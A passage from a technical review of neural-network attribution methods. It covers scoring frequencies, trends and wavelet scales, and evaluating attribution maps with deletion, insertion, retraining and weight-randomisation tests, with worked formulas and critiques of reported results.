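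In two of the ten layouts in the 2020 benchmark, the class depends on where the altered cells are and not on their values. In one of them, the altered cells lie in one period for the first class and in a different period for the second. A network could recognise the first class because the first period is altered or because the second period is not. The benchmark counts only the altered cells as informative, so a map that marked both periods would lose precision even if the network used both.

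## Attribution to frequencies, trends and scales instead of points

Benchmarks that plant a box or a spike in the input barely test attribution to a frequency or a trend. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, therefore simulated some series whose class depended on a particular stretch of time and others whose class depended on a "latent feature", such as the dominant frequency or the trend. They trained LSTMs and convolutional networks on these series and applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME, which failed systematically on the latent features. A longer version, *What about the Latent Space?*, added two more types of network and a real machine-maintenance dataset with known latent patterns.

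Some of this failure was unavoidable, because a map with one score per time step cannot score a frequency. Schröder and colleagues suggested redesigning Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to score latent features directly. Several later methods take a similar approach, keeping the trained network but scoring frequencies, trends or scales instead of points.

### Two waves and two filters

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a network by hand so that its workings are fully known. Its input is a pure wave, with a frequency of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second) in one class and about 4 Hz in the other. The network has two filters, one for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one for frequencies above it. After each filter, the network sets negative values to zero and averages the result over time. The output of each channel is

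$$f(x) = \frac{a\,b}{\pi},$$

where $a$ is the height of the wave and $b$ is the factor by which the filter amplifies that frequency. For a 1 Hz wave of height 1 and a filter with $b = 1$, the low-frequency channel returns 0.32 and the other channel returns almost nothing.

Over time, Integrated Gradients marks certain points in every cycle. One can calculate the scores for perfect filters and a flat baseline. Let $\theta$ be the position within the cycle, with the crest at $\theta = 0$, and multiply all scores by the number of samples to keep the figures readable. In the low-frequency channel, a sample of the 1 Hz wave scores

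$$\cos\theta\,\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\cos\theta\Big),$$

which is 1.14 at a crest and 0.14 at a trough. In the high-frequency channel, a sample of the 4 Hz wave scores $\tfrac12|\cos\theta|$, so crests and troughs both get 0.5. The scores are correct, but they tell a reader almost nothing about the filters. The reader may also wonder why troughs matter in one class and hardly at all in the other. The reason is that a low-pass filter also lets constant levels through.

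The frequency map assigns the entire output of 0.32 to the 1 Hz component for the slow wave and to the 4 Hz component for the fast one. This is far easier to read and agrees with how the network works. However, a pure wave is too easy a test. Every other frequency has zero amplitude, so with a zero baseline it scores zero whatever the network does, and by completeness the one frequency present must receive the entire output. A network that returned only the height of the tallest sample would also get a map with one marked frequency.

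A mixture of the two waves is a better test. The low-frequency channel filters out the 4 Hz wave, so the frequency map correctly assigns all the attribution to 1 Hz. The time map becomes even harder to read, because every sample now contains both waves. An eighth of a second after a shared crest, the sample's score is 0.67 with the 1 Hz wave alone. Adding the 4 Hz wave changes the score to −0.28, even though the channel filters that wave out.

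### How to move the scores

Let $T$ be a transform that turns the series $x$ into components $z = T(x)$, and let $T^{-1}$ be its inverse. Placing both in front of the network leaves its output unchanged:

$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big).$$

An attribution method can score the components $z$ as inputs to $g(z) = f(T^{-1}(z))$ without retraining the model. Vielhaben and colleagues call the inserted pair of $T$ and $T^{-1}$ a virtual inspection layer.

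Kechris and colleagues apply the idea to Integrated Gradients and call the result Cross-domain Integrated Gradients. With $\hat z$ as the transformed baseline, the score of component $k$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(z) = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k - \hat z_k)\right] d\alpha ,$$

with the derivative taken at the point $\hat z + \alpha(z - \hat z)$. As in ordinary Integrated Gradients, this is the average gradient times the distance from the baseline, but along a straight line in the new coordinates. Fourier components are complex numbers, whose two parts together describe the strength and timing of a wave. The formula treats the two parts as separate inputs and adds their scores. For components that are ordinary real numbers, it reduces to standard Integrated Gradients in the new coordinates. Completeness still holds.

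DFT-LRP, the version by Vielhaben and colleagues, starts from a finished LRP map. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) writes each of the $N$ samples as a sum of waves,

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_k r_k \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\Big),$$

where $r_k$ is the strength of wave $k$ and $\varphi_k$ is its shift in time. DFT-LRP divides the relevance $R_n$ of each sample among the waves according to how much each contributes to the sample's value:

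$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

(The printed formula leaves out $\sqrt N$ and has a minus sign before $\varphi_k$, which does not follow from the steps before it.) Suppose a sample has a relevance of 6 and a value of 3, made up of 5 from one wave and −2 from another. Its relevance per unit of value is 2, so the first wave receives 10 and the second receives −4. These add up to 6, and the total relevance of the recording stays the same.

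The fraction $R_n/x_n$ shows where the new scores come from. For gradient times input, it is simply the gradient at sample $n$. The same holds for Integrated Gradients with any real linear transform $x = Bz$. A straight line in the new coordinates is also a straight line in the old ones, so the average gradient $\bar g_n$ at each sample is the same for both maps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_n = (x_n - \hat x_n)\,\bar g_n, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_k = (z_k - \hat z_k)\sum_n B_{nk}\,\bar g_n .$$

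Here $B_{nk}$ is the value at sample $n$ of component $k$ at unit strength. For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues prove that their method gives the same scores as a virtual inspection layer on top of ordinary Integrated Gradients. Anyone who has the recording and its time map can therefore calculate the frequency map, as long as no sample equals its baseline value. The frequency map contains no new measurement of the network. Its main advantage is that it is easier to read, and this advantage is large in the mixed-wave example because the misleading ripples from the 4 Hz wave cancel when the formula sums over the samples.

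A non-linear transform, unlike a linear one, changes the inputs on which the method evaluates the network. The cepstrum, for example, takes the logarithm of the spectrum before transforming it back, so a straight line between two cepstra is a curve in the original coordinates.

### Tests with planted frequencies

Vielhaben and colleagues tested DFT-LRP on signals made of many waves plus random noise. The network almost always identified which of four target frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles per recording) a signal contained. Relevance was spread almost evenly across time points, but in the frequency map, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the target frequencies at low noise and 80% at high noise. The difference between noise levels disappeared when they left out frequencies above the range of the signals' waves, so it came from relevance assigned to pure noise. LRP, Integrated Gradients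 and gradient times input gave the same results on this nearly linear network. With the plain gradient, the shares were 51% at low noise and 46% at high noise.

The ground truth includes only the target frequencies that are present, so the test does not penalise an attribution method for leaving out the missing ones. But a network that outputs "5 and nothing else" also has to detect that 16, 32 and 53 are missing. A missing frequency has almost no amplitude, so it gets almost no score, just as a black pixel gets none with a black baseline.

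Splitting the recording into short windows, to show when each frequency occurs, made the results much worse. With windows a tenth as long as the recording, only 36% of the positive relevance fell on the targets when noise was low, and 29% when it was high. These windows can represent only frequencies that are multiples of 10 cycles per recording. All four targets fall between these frequencies, so their energy leaks into several of them. Windows half as long as the recording raised the figures to 80% and 67%.

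*FreqRISE* removes frequencies instead of using gradients. It deletes a random half of the frequencies, converts the rest back into a waveform and records the network's output for the class. After thousands of such trials, the score of a frequency is the average output over the trials that kept it:

$$\hat R_k = \frac{1}{M\,\mathbb{E}[m_k]}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f\big(T^{-1}(m^{(i)} \odot z)\big)\,m_k^{(i)} ,$$

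where $M$ is the number of trials and each mask $m^{(i)}$ contains a 1 for every frequency kept and a 0 for every frequency deleted. These are new queries, so the argument that the scores reuse the old gradients does not apply.

On similar planted signals, with a network trained on little noise, *FreqRISE* gave the highest scores to all the target frequencies, and Integrated Gradients and LRP each did so for 99% of them. With a network trained on noisy signals, *FreqRISE* stayed at 100%, but Integrated Gradients fell to 52% and LRP to 64%. The paper concludes that gradients are vulnerable to noise in the data, but its test signals contained no noise, so the cause is more likely a difference between the trained networks. Whatever the cause, removing frequencies was the more reliable way to find the targets.

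Natural sounds usually have energy in bands of neighbouring frequencies, not in single ones. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the signal into bands with a set of filters and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each band. It optimises the weights to preserve the predicted class, with a penalty once the average weight exceeds a chosen limit. Filters also avoid a side effect of deleting single frequencies. When Brüsch and colleagues kept only 124 to 130 Hz of a spoken "one" by setting all other frequencies to zero, oscillations appeared in parts of the recording where the original had none. A smoother filter for the same band did not cause this.

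Each test signal filled between one and ten of 32 frequency bands, chosen at random, and its class depended on which of four particular bands were among them. FreqRISE achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for FLEXtime and 0.62 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.09, so the frequencies it marked were nearly always correct but covered little of the informative bands. A method that learned weights for single frequencies scored 0.10, which suggests that using bands helped more than the optimisation did.

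*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) uses planted signals whose class depends on both time and frequency. One class oscillates slowly at the start and quickly at the end, and another does the reverse, so a map over time alone would mark the same two stretches for both. The paper's framework, SpectralX, perturbs cells in a grid of time windows and frequencies. The best of six perturbation methods reached an area under the precision curve of 0.55 and an area under the recall curve of 0.49. These figures are hard to interpret because the ground truth ranks cells by signal strength, so a method could get a perfect score by marking the strongest oscillations without using the network. The ground truth also includes both ends of the series, although either end is enough to identify the class.

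### Recordings of real signals

Vielhaben and colleagues also planted a shortcut in recordings of spoken digits. They added pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to the zeros in the training data. The network classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whichever digit the speaker had said. In the frequency map of a noisy zero, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, whereas for a network trained without the noise, it lay on the pitch of the voice and its multiples.

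The time map also hinted at the shortcut, because the silence before and after the word was relevant only for the network that used it. A careful reader could have become suspicious, but would not have known that the cause was low-frequency noise. However, the comparison appears to change the recording as well as the network, with noise added only for the network that had learned the shortcut. DFT-LRP multiplies by the strength of each wave, so strong noise could receive relevance even from a network that reacted to it only slightly. Maps of the ordinary network for the same noisy recording would have shown whether this happens without the shortcut.

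On ordinary spoken digits, LRP's frequency map was simpler than its time map: it had lower entropy, meaning its scores were concentrated on fewer elements. But it did no better in removal tests. In these tests, Vielhaben and colleagues either added the highest-scored elements to silence or deleted them from the full recording, then measured the average probability of the correct digit.

| Method and domain | Adding (higher is better) | Deleting (lower is better) | Entropy |
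|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, frequency | 0.66 | 0.28 | 6.00 |
| LRP, time | 0.73 | 0.28 | 6.69 |
| LRP, time and frequency | 0.69 | 0.31 | 7.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, frequency | 0.60 | 0.32 | 6.97 |
| Integrated Gradients, time | 0.34 | 0.35 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, time and frequency | 0.67 | 0.31 | 8.52 |

For Integrated Gradients, attributing to frequencies instead of samples nearly doubled the score for adding elements. Both maps use the same average gradients, so the improvement must come from what the test adds at each step. A few frequencies form a smooth sound, while a few scattered samples form a series of clicks. Vielhaben and colleagues caution that removing elements creates different artefacts in each domain, so the test cannot show which domain is more informative.

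The same problem affects a much larger difference that Kechris and colleagues report for a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points and 9 for random frequencies. A pulse has most of its energy in a few frequencies, so deleting the right 3% can remove most of the signal, while deleting the same share of time points leaves the pulse largely intact. A better comparison would have been to delete the signal's strongest frequencies, chosen without using the network.

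They also compared Fourier and cepstrum scores with TIMING, a version of Integrated Gradients for time points. The table shows the total change in the prediction as they replaced high-scoring elements with averages, so higher is better.

| Dataset | TIMING (time points) | Fourier | Cepstrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | 0.46 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| Boiler | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Epilepsy | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
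| Wafer | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Freezer | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

No domain scored highest in every case. The cepstrum's high scores may also reflect how much each replacement damages the signal, since changing one cepstral value alters the whole spectrum.

Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. For spoken digits, Kechris and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.19 for their frequency scores and 0.25 for Integrated Gradients with a virtual inspection layer (lower is better), yet they prove that the two methods are the same. They took the 0.25 from an earlier publication, so the gap must come from the network, the settings or the implementation.

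*FreqRISE* did best in the domains where one would expect the classes to differ. On the digit task, the network's average probability for the correct class during deletion (lower is better) was 0.21 for time points, 0.12 for frequencies and 0.08 for combinations of time and frequency. Digits differ in the order of their sounds as well as in their frequencies, which would explain why combining the two did better than frequencies alone. For the speaker's gender, where pitch is enough, adding time brought no improvement (0.226 for frequencies alone and 0.230 with time). Each map requires 10,000 runs of the network.

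Brüsch and colleagues compared frequency-based methods on six tasks by keeping only the top 10% of frequencies. The table gives the average probability of the correct class.

| Task | Random 10% | Integrated Gradients | FreqRISE | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Spoken digit | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Physical activity | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
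| Epilepsy | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sleep stage | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

FLEXtime was at or near the top on every task, but it had an advantage because Brüsch and colleagues used this same measure, on separate data, to choose the number and length of its filters for each task. On the epilepsy and arrhythmia tasks, a random selection scored above 0.8, so they barely distinguish the methods. A check on a single recording of a spoken "six" is more convincing. FLEXtime marked high frequencies that the other methods had largely missed, and the network still recognised the digit from those frequencies alone.

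With SpectralX, attributing to time-frequency cells instead of stretches of time made little difference to the removal scores. On nine standard datasets, Chung and colleagues measured how far the class probability fell when they removed the most important element. With their own method, the drop was 0.147 for stretches of time and 0.154 for cells, and the results varied by 0.04 to 0.08 between classifiers. They argue, reasonably, that an equal drop favours the cells as the more precise explanation, because removing a cell deletes only one frequency band while removing a stretch of time deletes all of them. Cell size made a larger difference on one heart dataset, where doubling the window length from 64 to 128 steps raised the drop from 0.06 to 0.16.

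The time-frequency explanations were also more stable when Chung and colleagues added noise, with 72% of their top eight elements unchanged, compared with 57% for the time explanations. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because they added the noise to the strengths of the frequencies for the time-frequency explanations and to the raw series for the time explanations.

### Scales in images

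In images, the counterpart to frequencies is wavelets, which are wave-like patterns of different sizes, positions and orientations. A wavelet transform describes an image by how much of each pattern the image contains. Large wavelets capture outlines and broad shapes, while small ones capture fine texture. Scores for wavelets can therefore add some of the "what" that Fel found missing from ordinary attribution maps.

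Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, present WCAM, a method that masks parts of an image's wavelet transform at random, rebuilds the image and measures how much of the variation in the model's output depends on each part. For a photograph of a fox, WCAM marked an ear at two scales, corresponding to the fur and the outline of the ear. On the hind leg, it marked only the overall shape. A pixel map would have marked the ear and the leg without separating the scales.

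They tested how well the scores predict the drop in the output when random groups of elements are removed. On VGG-16, the correlation was 0.20 for WCAM and 0.14 for Integrated Gradients on pixels. WCAM also did better on two of the three other networks. When they added up its scores across scales to get an ordinary pixel map, the correlations fell to between −0.04 and 0.02, so the advantage depended entirely on keeping the scales separate. Part of the advantage may come from a general property of photographs, since removing broad shapes usually lowers the output more than removing fine detail. A fixed ranking of scales that ignored the network might also have achieved a positive correlation.

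*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) presents WAM, a later method that uses gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient for the wavelets is the gradient for the pixels multiplied by the inverse transform. Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they added the highest-scored elements first, the average class probability was 0.45 for Integrated Gradients on wavelets and 0.11 on pixels. When they deleted those elements first, it was 0.05 and 0.11, where lower is better. With the same baseline, both versions again rely on the same average gradients, so most of the difference probably comes from adding and deleting wavelets rather than pixels. Adding wavelets gradually builds a recognisable picture, while adding pixels produces scattered dots. On audio, WAM was better at adding (0.44 against 0.27) but much worse at deleting (0.26 against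 0.05).

In another experiment, Kasmi and colleagues added up the importance of each scale over 1,000 photographs for four networks with the same architecture. One was an ordinary network, and the other three were trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network. The ordinary network relied more on fine scales and the resistant ones more on coarse scales, which agrees with earlier studies that filtered the images directly. The photographs were the same for all four networks, so the difference cannot come from visual salience alone.

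### Choosing the transform

All these methods need someone to choose the transform, and a wrong choice spreads the evidence out again. Suppose a recording of 8,000 samples is silent except for one click of height 1, and the network returns the value of that sample. The time map correctly gives the click a score of 1 and every other sample a score of 0. But a single click contains every frequency in equal strength, so the frequency map is flat, with a score of 1/8,000 for each of the 8,000 Fourier components.

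Frequencies over a whole recording also hide the order of events. Playing a recording backwards leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged, so a frequency map can't directly show that one sound has to come before another. Short windows restore some of the order, but they blur the frequencies, as the tests by Vielhaben and colleagues showed. Wavelets require a similar choice, because different wavelet families bring out different structures.

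A poor choice of domain can also produce clean-looking maps with a misleading meaning, as Kechris and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose the last value of a series is 12, which a standard decomposition splits into a trend of 10 and a seasonal effect of 2. A model forecasts the next value as 0.9 times the last one. With a baseline of zero, attribution gives the trend a score of 9 and the season a score of 1.8. The scores add up to the forecast of 10.8, but the split between them comes entirely from the decomposition, because the model uses only the sum of trend and season.

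Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) describe how such errors arise when a method removes parts of the input. Their framework, *timeXplain*, computes SHAP values for stretches of time, bands of frequencies, or the mean and standard deviation of a series. If a model relies on frequencies, removing a spike in time also changes the spectrum and therefore the output, so the spike looks important even though the model does not detect spikes. When they compared eight classifiers, the time maps of one that uses only frequencies and one that uses stretches of time had a median correlation of 0.56, while most pairs were below 0.40. They suggest that some of the similarities may be artefacts of this kind.

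Attributing to frequencies, trends or scales does not remove the mathematical limits on single scores either. If a network needs two frequencies together, each may get half the credit, just as it would if the network averaged them.

*FreqRISE* notes that no existing method can identify the right domain, so experts have to choose it. Trying several transforms and keeping the one that gives the most concentrated map is unreliable, because the concentration may come from the input alone. The pure wave's frequency map, for example, has a single peak whatever the network computes, because the input has only one frequency. Comparing several networks on the same inputs, as Kasmi and colleagues did, is a better way to tell whether a concentrated map reflects the network or only the signal.

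## Removal and randomisation tests on trained models

Ordinary photographs and recordings have no labels showing which inputs a network depends on, so researchers usually test attribution maps on them by removing inputs. If a map identifies the right inputs, removing the highest-scored ones should change the output quickly. The scores for frequency and wavelet maps are based on this reasoning, as are most comparisons of attribution methods on real data.

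### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the model's output as the experimenter replaces inputs with a baseline value, starting with the highest-scored input. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the inputs in the same order. A good attribution map should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large one under the insertion curve.

Suppose a model multiplies five inputs by weights and adds up the results:

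| Input | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| E | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The output is 20. Gradient times input ranks the inputs A, B, C, D, E, and setting them to zero in that order gives outputs of 20, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0. With straight lines between the points and both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1, the area is

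$$\frac{1}{5 \cdot 20}\Big(\tfrac{20}{2} + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\Big) = 0.32 .$$

The plain gradient ranks the inputs E, C, B, A, D. As they are removed in that order, the output falls from 20 to 19, 16, 10, 2 and 0, and the deletion area is 0.57. The insertion areas are 0.68 for gradient times input and 0.43 for the gradient. Some recent papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.36 for gradient times input and −0.14 for the gradient. *READ* (2026) reports this difference for maps of video clips, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the two areas directly.

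Gradient times input performs best here only because the test removes an input by setting it to zero. If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5, the output shifts on average by half the input's weight, whatever the input's value. That shift is 2 for E and 0.5 for A, so ranking inputs by gradient now puts the most influential ones first.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for linear models in general. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal if removal means zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it means added noise. (The second result needs the size of the change to count. Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so it would not lower a deletion curve.)

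They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image. The insertion ranking was more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution. Insertion starts with an empty picture, so the highest-scoring maps are those that most quickly turn it into something the network can handle.

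Every replacement that Picard and colleagues tested either removed information poorly or produced strange images. For most replacements, the network predicted a class with high confidence even when the replacement filled the whole image.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a trained model loses because images with pixels removed look unlike its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

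ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-scored pixels in each image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. By this measure, the gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than a random ranking. Two variants that average the squared scores, or take the variance of the scores, over noisy copies of the image did much better.

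ROAR evaluates a retrained network, not the one that the map explains, and this difference matters more than Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the other twelve first, following the worst possible ranking. The original model's accuracy fell early, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative inputs were being removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

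However, all 16 inputs in their formula share a common noise term, so the twelve uninformative inputs are suppressors. The original model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four, so its accuracy should fall without them. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative inputs with each other. The ordinary removal test therefore gave the correct result for the original model, and ROAR measured where the data contain information about the label.

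Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a simpler example with two pixels. The first pixel is the label and the second is a coin toss. Some maps mark the first pixel and others the second, depending on the model or method. Replacing them all with one fixed map that marks the first pixel removes all information about the model from the maps but improves the ROAR score.

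Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed area. Suppose the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole whose position reveals the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on the black-and-white masks of removed pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

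A worthless map can also look good because of its shape. On bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each picture at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, though neither choice used the network. Blurring real attribution maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the model, as they stress, but it could still make a map more accurate, just as reversing an upside-down ranking would. The rectangles are therefore the clearer evidence, and a reason to compare each map with a random one of similar shape.

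### Better replacements and fine-tuned networks

Rong and colleagues propose filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. Their procedure, ROAD, skips the retraining that ROAR requires and takes less than 1% of its computing time. The results are also more consistent. The correlation between the rankings from removing the highest-scored pixels first and from removing the lowest-scored first rose from 0.01 with a fixed fill colour to 0.58 with the new fill.

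This repair removes too little. A missing pixel in a smooth area gets almost exactly its old value back, so the image keeps its overall brightness, much as a time series keeps a slow trend under Dynamask's averaging. The ROAD score also still favours compact shapes, since blurring improved it in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Another approach, used by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) in *F-Fidelity*, is to fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, so that it can handle incomplete inputs. They then remove a random selection of the highest-scored elements, never more than were missing during fine-tuning. To test the measure, they added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method, so that they knew the correct order of the versions. On images, time series and text, their measure recovered this order better than earlier measures, which sometimes gave better scores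 to completely random maps. The test shows that the measure can detect added noise. It is harder to test whether it ranks two different methods correctly, because nobody knows the right order. The limit on removal also makes the measure less sensitive to signals spread across many inputs, since removing a small share of them may hardly affect the output.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tuned networks on photographs, half of which had one random patch missing. They then deleted each patch in turn and compared the drop in output with the patch's total attribution. Because the missing patch is random, its position cannot reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. They compared 23 methods on ImageNet. Networks designed to be explainable, such as BagNet, had the most accurate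 attribution maps.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs (76.1% before and 76.9% after), but when the most damaging patches were deleted, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%. The fine-tuned network therefore responds differently to missing patches, which is the behaviour the test measures. A user who wants to explain the original network has to assume that both networks rely on the same evidence.

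### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) keep the input fixed and change the network. They replace its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compare the new maps with the original. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps stay the same in either test, they cannot depend on what the network learned.

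Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were scrambled. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge filter. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network computes, which is a good reason not to judge such maps by eye.

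Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond to it too, and both maps may be right. They designed tasks on which a trained network should differ from a random one. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. It therefore passed this test, although it produced many false alarms in the experiments with planted hospital tags.

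*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. The test favours noisy methods, since a map of fresh random noise never resembles the previous map and so passes perfectly. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, those pixels stay irrelevant after the scrambling, and a faithful map will still give them low scores. In a ResNet-34, whose shortcuts carry signals past each layer, the outputs after scrambling a single layer still correlated with the originals.

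The randomisation test can thus detect a method that ignores the weights, but the amount of change is a poor way to rank the others. Binder and colleagues also covered image regions with blur and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse under randomisation. They take this as evidence against the randomisation ranking. The result could equally reflect a weakness in the covering test, since blurring edges and high-contrast structures probably harms any image classifier.

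### Removal scores against known answers

Researchers can check the removal test itself by planting known signals in the data. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (June 2025) does this with series of 150 time steps. Each series contains noise and one pattern (a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend) at a random position. In four of the eight datasets, the pattern is twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long. The study trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and computed attribution maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

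Its removal score compares two orders of deletion. Let $p^{\text{low}}_i$ be the predicted probability after replacing the $i$ lowest-scored steps, and $p^{\text{high}}_i$ the probability after replacing the $i$ highest-scored ones. The score is

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \big(p^{\text{low}}_i - p^{\text{high}}_i\big),$$

where $m$ is the length of the pattern. The replacements are zeros, or noise like that in the background. A second score measures how well the map matches the pattern's true position, with 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

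The two scores often gave opposite results. The maps matched the true position better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal score was better for class 0 in six. For example, the ResNet's occlusion maps scored 0.68 for locating strong sine waves and 0.31 for weak ones, but their removal scores, with the removed values set to zero, were 0.23 and 0.56. Across individual series, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

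The results differed between networks, which is not visible in these averages. With the ResNet, the weaker class got the better removal score in all 18 comparisons of pulses, sine waves and trends of different heights. With InceptionTime, the stronger or longer pattern scored better more often than not. The reversal may therefore depend more on how each network responds to damaged series than on the maps. If a network predicts class 1 whenever a series looks unusual, its confidence in class 1 stays high in both orders of deletion and the score is near zero, however good the map is.

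The known answer is also open to dispute because, as the study acknowledges, a network may recognise a raised level by its two edges. A faithful map would then mark the edges and miss most of the window. The disagreement between the two scores therefore shows that a removal score is a poor guide to where the pattern lies, but it doesn't show which score is closer to what the network does.

### Contributions that cancel

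Suppose four readings contribute 0.3, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 to a patient's predicted risk. A map that correctly ranks the first two highest scores poorly if the experimenter removes both at once, because the two contributions cancel and the prediction stays the same. A worse map that ranks the two small contributions highest scores better, because removing them changes the prediction by 0.1.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this flaw has distorted research on time series, because it favours methods whose top scores all push in one direction. They propose the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which removes the points one at a time and adds up the size of every change:

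$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-scored points, and $F$ is the list of class probabilities. If we count only the predicted risk, the good map now gets 0.6 and the worse map still gets 0.1.

The table shows the effect on a small recurrent network that predicts deaths from hospital records. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods designed for time series. TIMING averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, each of which keeps random stretches of the series at their original values.

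| Method | Share of predictions unchanged after removing 10% (lower is better) | CPD after 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Keeping the signs is enough to move Integrated Gradients to the top of the first column, so Jang and colleagues are right that this column is weak evidence of which method is more accurate. But signed and unsigned rankings have different uses. A doctor who wants to know what supported the prediction needs the positive contributions, and removing only those avoids the cancellation.

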